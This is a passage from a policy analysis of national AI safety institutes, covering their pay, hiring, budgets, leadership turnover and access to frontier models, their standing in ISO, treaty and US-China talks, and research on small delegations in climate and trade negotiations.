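The pay gap for policy staff may matter more for international talks, because they are more likely than technical staff to join a delegation. The midpoint of the companies' salary range is about four times the UK institute's for policy staff, compared with about 2.2 times for technical staff. The comparison probably exaggerates the policy gap, since the UK figures are starting salaries. Companies presumably also have fewer policy jobs than engineering jobs.

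Experts join the companies for access as well as money. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the Transformer newsletter, Celia Ford suggests that access "may be even more tempting than money", because outsiders can't see the newest models or how companies make decisions about them. The UK institute can compete on access as long as companies show its testers models before release. If it loses that access, its recruitment will probably suffer too.

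The UK could afford to close the gap in base pay. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff from the midpoint of their range to the companies' midpoint would cost about £14 million ($18 million) a year, roughly a fifth of the institute's £66 million budget. This leaves out pensions, taxes and shares. Getting permission to pay so far above the civil service scales might be harder than finding the money. The US centre's problem is more basic, because its whole budget of $10 million a year would pay for only 30 people at the companies' midpoint.

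### Hiring rules

The EU's AI Office hires under the European Commission's employment rules, which Gardhouse and colleagues call rigid. Drawing on press reports, they describe slow recruitment, internal administrative requirements and pressure to balance staff numbers across member states. These obstacles have made it harder to fill vacancies, including leadership posts. An engineer might accept a company's offer while the Commission is still processing the application, and a strong candidate might be rejected because the office already employs many people from the same country.

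The rules slow hiring but don't stop it. In late 2025 the office reportedly had 125 staff, against a target of 140. But the 125 include lawyers, economists and operations staff in six units, one of which is called "AI for Societal Good", so the office could still lack people who understand advanced models.

The target may be too low. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI proposed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the AI Act.

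A bigger budget would pay for those posts, but the office would still have to fill them through the same procedures. Member states are also hiring for their own regulators. Germany's draft law provided for 100 posts at its national body, so the Brussels office may have to compete with that body for the same specialists.

### Changes at the top of the US centre

Three people led the US centre between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. This account comes from anonymous sources in a Washington Post report, summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic and that some senior White House figures hadn't known in advance that he had been chosen.

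Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The anonymous explanation is plausible, but the government hasn't confirmed it.

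Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns that week. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, about three months later, without giving a reason. A department official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the department's April statement had simply called him the next director.

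Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still didn't have one.

The US institute had an earlier leadership gap in February 2025, when Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left soon after the change of president (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). She had overseen cooperation with foreign institutes and the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, staff faced possible layoffs and neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head, according to Fortune (2025).

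Turnover like this probably hurts international work more than it hurts testing. A tester can finish an evaluation under an acting director, but a foreign institute planning joint work for the next two years needs to know who will be in charge. An acting head may also hesitate to commit scarce staff to a standard that takes three years.

It may also put off good candidates. Burns gave up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, according to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump. Many people who know advanced models well have worked for one of the companies that build them. They now have reason to fear that a former employer's quarrel with the White House could cost them a government job, and a higher salary would do little to protect them from that.

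The UK institute filled its own vacancy for a director, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026.

### A budget that Congress sets each year

No law establishes the US centre, so the Commerce Department was able to rename it in 2025 without a vote in Congress. Its regular funding depends on yearly budget decisions, so managers can't safely promise an expert a job for the full length of a standards project. The UK institute has less of this problem because the government has set its research funding for four years.

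A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would give the centre a legal basis and ten times its present budget. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That is more than the UK institute's current budget. A much lower figure, the $20 million a year mentioned earlier, is also before Congress.

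The draft has moved slowly since then. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill from Obernolte to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split the wider draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have had to go through up to eight committees. The bills assigned to the Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte said the bills could be combined for a vote in December.

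In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The text it describes would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill, its sponsors will have to start again in one that Democrats control. Democrats won the Senate, and they lead the new House by 259 to 173 or more, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

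The main obstacle to the funding may be another part of the package, which would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer expected House Democrats to oppose the draft before the elections and reported that Republican leaders were sceptical too. The funding has sponsors in both parties, so it could be reintroduced without the part on state laws, but that would take longer.

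The bill would authorise Congress to spend $100 million on the centre, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its regular budget bills. Passing the bill would make the centre harder to abolish, though its funding would still depend on yearly decisions.

Congress might also give some of the centre's work to other parts of government. Under the June draft, the centre would have licensed the private auditors who check AI companies. The related FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would give that power to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A rival bill from 10 November would require companies to submit new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported. Foreign institutes would then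 have to work out which American body knows most about a model, and an intelligence agency is likely to share less than the centre would.

### Urgent tests and slow standards

The people who test models are also the people who could best draft a testing standard or explain a test to a delegation, but tests tend to be more urgent. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House has made the US centre one of its main ways to judge whether a new model is a step change in capability. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whereas a standards committee can usually wait longer than 30 days for comments.

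New models come out too often for testing to be occasional work. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If the US centre had spent the 30 days before each launch testing that model, it would have been testing all four at once for about ten days in late August. The centre also tests Chinese models after their release, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

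If a new model needs testing in the same week as a standards meeting, a manager will probably keep the best experts on the testing. This is an inference, and there seems to be no documented case of an institute pulling staff off standards work to run a test.

The two kinds of work also help each other. An expert who has just spent a month finding out how a test fails can help the people writing a standard for that test, but struggles to find a free week to do it.

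More money would help, because a larger team could test models and attend meetings at the same time. The benefit might come slowly, since new testers need training, and it would be smaller if Congress also gave the centre new duties.

### Access to the newest models

Testers are useful in international talks largely because they know what current models can do. Someone who has tested the latest model can tell a delegation whether a proposed test would catch a dangerous capability, how long the test would take and how easily users could get around a safeguard. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, so testers without access to new models have to rely on what companies publish or other governments pass on, and the delegation could get much of that without an institute.

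An institute can test some models after public release, as any customer can. It can't do this when a company gives a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The UK institute wasn't one of those partners. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. De Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

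Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

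The request may not have been aimed at the UK in particular. The June order had already provided for the US government to see new models before other partners. But even a month's delay matters to an institute that wants to report on a model before its release.

The timing was awkward for Britain because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the UN General Assembly that week, proposing a leading role for the institute in AI regulation and safety and presenting Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. British experts who need the US government's goodwill to access a model may find it hard to contradict the American delegation about it. There is no evidence that this has happened, but other governments could reasonably suspect it.

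The restriction seems to have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the same month that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. He also didn't promise that the access would last, and said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

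More money wouldn't have prevented these problems. Bloomberg described the UK institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it still depends on voluntary agreements that a foreign government can disrupt.

A legal right to information would probably help more. The EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to investigate the most capable models on the European market and requires companies to notify it when they expect a model in training to reach the threshold for systemic risk. A company could still avoid some of these duties by keeping a model out of Europe. The office also needs powerful computers to run its own tests, and Gardhouse and colleagues found its plans for obtaining them unclear. The UK institute has a weaker legal claim to see models but is better equipped to test them because it has priority access to public computers.

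### Are the institutes small on purpose?

One can argue that the institutes have no shortage, because governments gave the first ones a narrow task and no regulatory powers, and ministries already employ negotiators. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led meetings on the sidelines of the G7 about wider access to advanced models, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On this view, an institute that hired its own diplomats would duplicate the ministry's work and have less money for tests.

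Private testing is another reason to keep the institutes small. AI companies are promoting outside evaluation firms, and Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if the largest companies rely on those firms or on their own systems.

The argument is fairly convincing about negotiators, since a testing body has no obvious reason to employ many lawyers and diplomats. It is weaker about testers, because a ministry's legal department won't have anyone who tested last month's model. Private testing firms may know the model well, but AI companies can limit their access or stop using them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the rival bill on NSA reviews, also says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government's own.

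The British and American bodies run similar tests on very different budgets, so a narrow task doesn't explain their current budgets either. If the UK's budget is roughly what the work costs, the American one is far too low.

Even when a ministry supplies the negotiators, an institute needs experts with time to brief them. Lutnick could negotiate at the G7 without Fall in the room, but someone had to tell him what the models could do and which risks came with wider access. An institute that supports several sets of talks has to set aside staff time for these briefings, and the same few experts may be needed for a test at the same time.

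## Can an institute speak for its country?

An AI safety institute usually can't speak for its country. It can advise its country's negotiators in almost any forum, but the Network is the only one where institutes have their own seats, and the Network's agreements are not binding. Elsewhere, a standards body, a foreign ministry or another department holds the seat, and the institute needs the seat holder's permission to take part.

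The lack of a seat matters most when governments decide what to negotiate and whom to send, and least when experts draft a technical text, because the people who write it often influence it more than the people who vote on it.

### Who holds the seat?

Fort explains that each country can have only one member in ISO, usually its national standards body. The British member is the British Standards Institution, and the American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit. So neither NIST nor the US centre casts the American vote.

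That leaves an institute with two ways to take part. It can advise its national member on how to vote, or the member can nominate one of its staff to a working group, where experts write the drafts. Fort thinks these experts should look for scientific consensus and disregard national interests. Similarly, under the ISO/IEC Directives, the common rules of the two organisations, experts have long been appointed by national members but act in a personal capacity. An institute's expert may thus have the most influence over a standard in a role where they do not formally represent anyone.

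ISO and IEC take up projects that their members propose, so an institute that wants a standard on testing for biological risks first has to persuade its national member to propose one.

The EU has no seat in the joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, because only countries can be members. But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which asks CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act. A standard gives companies its legal benefit only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This gives the Commission something close to a veto, and the other institutes don't seem to have any similar power.

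Two other standards organisations have different membership rules. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers lets individuals and companies join its standards work, so an institute's staff could take part without their national body's help, but Fort found that participants were disproportionately American. The International Telecommunication Union is a UN agency whose members are governments, so a ministry holds the seat. According to Fort, critics complained of low-quality or politically motivated proposals there, and some major US companies dropped out.

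The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the basic rules for who can represent a state in making a treaty. A president, prime minister or foreign minister can do so because of the office they hold. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document that authorises them to negotiate or sign. If someone acts for a state without authority, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. A government could give full powers to the head of its AI safety institute, but it is much more likely to choose a diplomat or a minister. Shabana Mahmood, then the justice secretary, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention for the UK in September 2024.

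A delegation to the UN General Assembly needs credentials from the head of state or government or the foreign minister, and the Assembly's rules of procedure limit it to five representatives and five alternates. But it can bring as many advisers and technical experts as it needs, and the head of the delegation can let an adviser act as a member of a committee. A foreign ministry could therefore include an AI tester in its delegation without any change in the law.

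Each country's institute represents it in the Network. If a country has no institute, another government office does. The members' guidance isn't binding, so an institute can agree to it without treaty powers, and its ministers can later ignore it.

### What can each institute commit to?

The institutes also differ in their legal position at home.

The UK institute is a directorate of a government department and has no separate legal existence. Its director can arrange to compare test results with a foreign institute, but only a minister can make a promise on behalf of the UK. Two politicians, Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, signed even the April 2024 memorandum on joint testing between the British and American institutes.

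The US centre, a unit of an agency within the Commerce Department, has been good at making agreements with companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then. International agreements are harder because under the Case-Zablocki Act nobody can conclude one for the United States without first consulting the secretary of state.

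The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the institutes, but those powers apply to companies, not foreign governments. The AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts that work to the office. The Commission must still decide on any fine. Before the Commission can negotiate a treaty, it needs authorisation from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

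Singapore's institute is part of Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Such hosts can sign research contracts in their own name. For a small joint study, that may give the institute more freedom than a ministry directorate has, because a university's contract doesn't commit the government. An institute with a research host can also have a basis in law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute under the science minister.

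| Legal position | Example | What it can probably decide alone | Who has to agree to more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate of a ministry | UK institute | Test methods, research, technical exchanges | Ministers |
| Unit of a Commerce Department agency | US centre | Test methods, technical advice, details of tests agreed with companies | NIST and the Commerce Department, plus consultation of the State Department for an international agreement |
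| Regulator | EU AI Office | Daily supervision of companies, technical exchanges | The Commission for fines, the Council for treaty talks |
| Part of a university or research institute | Singapore, South Korea | Research and its publication | The host for contracts, the ministry for a national position |

The third column is inferred from each body's legal position. An institute's internal rules may give it less freedom, for example by requiring a minister's approval before it publishes a test.

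### Fort's case for the institutes

In 2024, Fort argued that the institutes were well placed to contribute to international standards for three reasons. They employed technical experts and were part of government, which gave them credibility. They were already working with one another across borders. And they could bring together companies, researchers and others at home, so they could represent the public interest as well as industry's.

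The last point matters in ISO and IEC because most of their national members are general standards organisations without much knowledge of advanced AI. These members gather positions from whoever takes part in their country, and Fort feared that companies could capture the process. An institute that acted as the national member's main adviser on AI could reduce this risk. Unlike ISO and IEC, it wouldn't depend on income from selling standards, so it could publish its own work for free.

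Fort judged three possible forms of cooperation by their speed in responding to new technology, their legitimacy and their expertise.

| Who would take part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories of the 2024 Seoul declaration, through the Network | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
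| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work internally |

These scores are Fort's judgements, not measurements. SC 42's low score for expertise seems harsh for a subcommittee with hundreds of experts, though probably few of them test the most advanced models.

She thought governments could use both the Network and SC 42. The Network could write a standard quickly among like-minded countries and then submit it to SC 42, whose wider membership would give the standard more legitimacy. Countries outside the group might also copy it, as they have copied EU rules. But China might reject it as the work of a rich countries' club, and the established standards organisations might resent the competition.

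Fort also noted that most of the institutes, especially the UK's, would need a new mandate and more staff to set standards through the Network. Working through SC 42 would be easiest because the procedure already existed, but the institutes would have the smallest role there.

Later events support parts of this argument. The US centre's agreements with all five leading American AI companies show that a government testing body can bring an industry together without legal powers. SC 42 has become more representative, growing from 39 voting members when Fort wrote to 49 in 2025. But Fort seems to have overestimated how much weight governments would give the institutes' expertise when choosing their representatives.

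### Was the US centre left out of Gold Eagle?

Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026, is mainly a programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. The US centre isn't one of the agencies running it, but this is weaker evidence against Fort than it seems.

Gold Eagle's legal basis is President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) required the Treasury secretary to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The section doesn't mention the Commerce Department, NIST or the US centre. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (National Law Review, 2026) confirms that Gold Eagle implements this section and leaves the order's separate process for testing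 models unchanged.

The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, citing Bloomberg, described a wider programme in which developers can also voluntarily submit models for evaluation before release, and said the government was developing the platform with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. If Gold Eagle does evaluate models, the centre's absence is a bigger setback, but the order doesn't give the clearinghouse that task.

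Section 3 of the order is better evidence because it covers the testing of advanced models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA also lead this work. They must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. But the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting a shorter list of officials that excludes Commerce and NIST. The order never names the US centre.

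The centre may still do much of the practical work. In October, CNA reported that the centre had a role in the government's framework for testing models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, found that the order left unclear the roles in technical work such as benchmarking. The framework might clarify those roles, but the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

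The order's testing process also covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves the centre's work on biological and chemical risks in place. The main consequence for international talks is probably that other countries' experts won't be able to check what an American delegation is told about whether a model is dangerous in a cyber-attack, because the official answer will come from the NSA's classified process.

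The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, may reduce the centre's influence further. Its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to write a report on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It isn't clear whether the centre will help write it.

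### Who runs the dialogue between the US and China?

The Treasury seems to lead on the American side. After the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on a "protocol", mainly to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan for a dialogue between the governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

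After the presidents met again in Washington in September, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The countries also agreed on a separate channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent had concentrated on this channel in the preparatory meetings. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

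On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Testing models before release is the US centre's main job, yet there seems to be no public record of the centre taking part in the dialogue. It may have briefed Bessent privately.

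The dialogue covers subjects close to those Fort proposed for cooperation between the US and China. Her example of a suitable standard was a plan for responding to incidents, and she expected testing bodies to negotiate. The governments took up the subject but gave the negotiations to a finance ministry and the presidents' advisers.

The presidents' third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) had reported that it would advance the new dialogue. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed AI shouldn't take major military action autonomously. The Chinese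 account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was vaguer. In it, Xi calls for closer communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

None of this required testers, because a president can promise to keep humans in charge of weapons without knowing how to evaluate a model. Testers become more useful if the governments try to agree on what counts as a serious incident or how to check a model before its release. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Global Times that working teams on both sides should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. This might be the centre's best chance to take part.

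One possible reason to keep the centre out is that its parent, the Commerce Department, restricts China's access to advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department issued new rules on remote access to some of these chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that the AI talks would go better if chips were discussed in separate meetings. But this doesn't explain the choice of the Treasury very well, because the Treasury and the State Department helped to draft the latest restrictions, according to NDTV.

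It is harder to say who leads on the Chinese side. The foreign ministry announced the dialogue, but that doesn't show who conducts it, and it isn't clear that any Chinese testing body takes part.

China also has no single equivalent of the UK institute. In 2024 Fort named two organisations that do similar work, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. China's standards work through CAICT covered deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and China had a draft standard for the tests a generative model has to pass before registration.

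In February 2025 these two organisations joined Tsinghua University and several others in presenting themselves abroad as the China AI Safety and Development Association. The coalition's main purpose seems to be to represent China in international discussions rather than to test models. An American tester looking for a Chinese counterpart might therefore need to approach CAICT about standards, a laboratory about research and the association for an introduction, and none of them necessarily speaks for the Chinese government.

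### Would formal standing help?

The June order is a good argument for giving centres formal standing in law, which would make them harder to overlook. The order gives tasks and deadlines to the agencies it names, and leaves a decision to the director of the NSA. It doesn't mention the US centre, which had tested more models than most governments ever will.

A legal basis in domestic law doesn't authorise an institute to represent its country internationally, though. The bills before Congress could make the centre permanent, but they couldn't give it the American vote in ISO. The European Commission's AI Office already has a legal basis and strong powers over companies, but the Commission still needs the member states' permission to negotiate a treaty.

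The argument for an advisory role is that it protects an institute's technical credibility. Foreign experts have more reason to trust a test result if the body that produced it doesn't also have to defend its government's position. An advisory institute also suits forums where experts are meant to act in a personal capacity, such as ISO's working groups. If the institute also cast its country's vote, other members might read every technical comment as a negotiating move.

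The US centre's political troubles weaken this argument. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says the centre has stopped publishing its research and has a new informal link to the White House. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others think the link could bring it more prominence and money.

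An advisory role therefore seems to protect an institute's credibility only if it can publish results its government dislikes. An institute with that freedom would gain little from a vote in ISO, which would mostly give it the administrative work of a national standards body. It would gain more from a rule requiring negotiators to consult it before they agree to anything about testing. Such a rule would have given the US centre a part in the dialogue with China without making it responsible for the American position.

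## What happens to small delegations in other negotiations?

Small delegations miss more meetings than large ones and tend to speak less. Whether they get worse results is much less certain, because few researchers have measured results and the countries that send few people are often poor and weak in other ways. Some small teams do well, mostly by concentrating on a few subjects and sending the same experienced people year after year.

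The evidence comes from studies of climate, trade and UN talks. There seems to be no comparable study of AI negotiations, so any conclusion about AI safety institutes is an inference.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A delegation can attend a meeting, speak at it, change the text, and get a result that helps its country, but none of these steps guarantees the next. For example, an island state might persuade a climate summit to add a sentence about rising seas but get no money for sea walls.

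Each of these outcomes is harder to measure than the one before. Official lists show who attended, and reporters in the room note who spoke. To find out who changed the text, a researcher has to compare drafts and trace each change to the government that asked for it. To judge whether the result was favourable, the researcher also has to know what the government wanted at the start, which governments often hide during negotiations. This is probably why most studies measure attendance or speaking, even when the researchers are mainly interested in influence.

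### Who attends?

Kaya and Schofield (2020), in *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?*, examined the delegations at the annual UN climate summits from 1995 to 2015. They found that a country's resources and its interest in fossil fuels were important in determining how many people it sent. Extra wealth made delegations larger, but only up to a point. Countries far from the host city sent fewer people. They found only limited evidence that countries more vulnerable to climate change sent more.

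The pattern was changing as that period ended. *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations* (Martinez, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) compares the summits of 2000 to 2014 with the four from 2015 to 2018. In the 2000s, average delegation size rose with each income group, from the poorest countries to the richest. At the Paris summit in 2015, low-income and lower-middle-income countries had the largest delegations on average for the first time.

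The change also appears among the 50 largest delegations, excluding the host country and the EU. High-income countries' share fell from 54% before Paris to 30% afterwards, while low-income countries' share rose from 8% to 22%. Sub-Saharan African countries sent 21 of the 50, up from eight.

Martinez and colleagues don't know what caused this. They suggest that some people from campaign groups may have joined national delegations instead of attending in their own right. The number of campaigners attending in their own right fell after the 2009 summit, around the time the pattern of delegation sizes began to change. If so, the countries gained delegates and perhaps some expertise, but not necessarily more negotiators.

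A large delegation at a summit is also weak evidence of a country's presence at the technical meetings in between. Klöck and Castro (2022), in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, counted the government delegates that 112 countries with at most 11 million people sent to 26 climate summits and 28 smaller interim sessions between 1995 and 2019. The average delegation had 12 people at a summit and four at an interim session. On average, 13 of the 112 countries missed each summit and 27 missed each interim session.

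Some countries send far fewer delegates to interim sessions than to summits. The Republic of the Congo averaged 34 delegates at summits and two at interim sessions, while Singapore averaged 21 and 14. Klöck and Castro cite a count in which Guinea sent 398 people to Paris and two to the next session in Bonn.

The interim sessions are probably a better comparison for most AI talks than the summits, because they are smaller and more technical. Small countries' delegations to these sessions have grown much less, from an average of three people before 2008 to five afterwards. The change that Martinez and colleagues found at the summits may therefore have done little for poorer countries in the sessions where experts work through the details.

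### Who speaks?

States with equal speaking rights don't speak equally often. In an article from the University of Freiburg, Diana Panke, a political scientist who studied small states in the UN General Assembly, called the tension there between formal equality and real inequality "immense". Across 520 negotiations in many international organisations, powerful states and states with a wide range of interests spoke most. States also spoke more in small organisations than in large ones. The states that spoke least were small ones with neither a regional group to rely on nor a government that could work out national positions effectively.

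Diplomats can't say much without instructions from their government. Some from less effective governments have described waiting days for a minister's decision while the discussion at the UN went on without them. A slow ministry can therefore keep even a large delegation silent.

The pandemic made it possible to study attendance more rigorously. Scientists write long reports for the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and governments then approve, line by line, a short summary of each. Governments approved the summaries of three main reports in each of two rounds, meeting in person in 2013 and 2014 and online in 2021 and 2022. Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024) compared the two rounds in *Government participation in virtual negotiations*.

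Delegations might have grown between the rounds for other reasons, such as greater political interest in climate change. To allow for this, Bayer and colleagues used a fourth document, the synthesis report, which governments approved in person both times. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, works like this:

effect of meeting online = growth in delegation size for a main report − growth in delegation size for the synthesis report

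Suppose a country sent three people to the first session on a main report and six to the second, while its delegation for the synthesis report grew from one to three. The online format would then account for only one of the three people added to the main report delegation.

The average effect was about 1.5 extra delegates per country, ranging from 1.2 to 2.0 across the three reports. That is a large increase, since the average in-person delegation in the data had fewer than two people. The method assumes that delegations for both kinds of report would have grown equally without the move online. Bayer and colleagues couldn't verify this, so they call their results correlational.

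The extra delegates didn't necessarily speak. To measure speaking, Bayer and colleagues counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, mentioned each country in its accounts of the online sessions. India, Saudi Arabia and the United States together received about a third of the mentions for each report. Saudi Arabia had only seven delegates at one of these sessions, while Argentina, Malaysia and Turkey averaged between 10 and 15 and were largely silent.

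Larger delegations spoke more overall, but this link was weaker for countries farther from Europe, and the timetable largely followed European office hours. For the countries with the worst hours, the link was not statistically detectable. In one two-week session, only eight of the 106 negotiating hours fell between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. in Vanuatu. The hours were similarly bad for some rich countries, including Australia, Japan and South Korea.

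These figures on speaking are weaker evidence than those on attendance. The bulletin isn't a transcript, and a mention doesn't show whether other governments accepted the point. Bayer and colleagues also counted mentions only for the online round, so they can't show whether a country would have spoken more in person. Governments in distant time zones may have registered extra people so they could negotiate in shifts overnight. If so, their delegations would look less active for their size even if each shift did its job.

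### Who changes the text?

Governments also send written comments on draft IPCC summaries before the line-by-line approval. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, used these comments to study which governments try to change the text and which passages they focus on. Governments commented more when national interests were at stake, and concentrated on passages that could affect their own industries. This was true of countries that depend on oil, eat a lot of beef, or are especially vulnerable to climate change.

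The comments show attempts to change the text, and some of these fail. But Bayer and Crippa mention one that succeeded, in which governments insisted that UN climate reports shouldn't group countries by wealth and past emissions. The governments very likely feared that these groupings would later be used to decide who had to cut emissions or pay.

*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the tactics that chairs, scientific authors and delegates can use to influence an IPCC summary. A country whose scientists help write the report may therefore have some influence over it before its delegation arrives, and studies that count delegates don't measure that influence.

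It isn't clear how much a larger delegation helps a country change a text. One good lawyer or scientist may be enough to read the draft and write comments on a few important passages. The number of people probably matters more in the final session, when governments discuss several disputed passages in separate rooms at the same time.

### Who gets a favourable result?

The most optimistic evidence comes from trade. In *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, Jones and Deere Birkbeck drew on the views of more than 80 trade negotiators from 30 small states and concluded that small developing countries can have a decisive influence on the outcome. Most of this evidence is the negotiators' own judgement. They know the talks better than outsiders do, but people who have spent years on a negotiation may overestimate how much they achieved.

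Case studies supplemented the survey and interviews. Benin had few resources and weak government institutions, but pressure from cotton farmers and strong leadership by a few individuals helped it gain some influence. Lobbying by the tuna industry shaped Papua New Guinea's position in talks with the EU. Both governments knew what they wanted because a domestic industry had made that clear.

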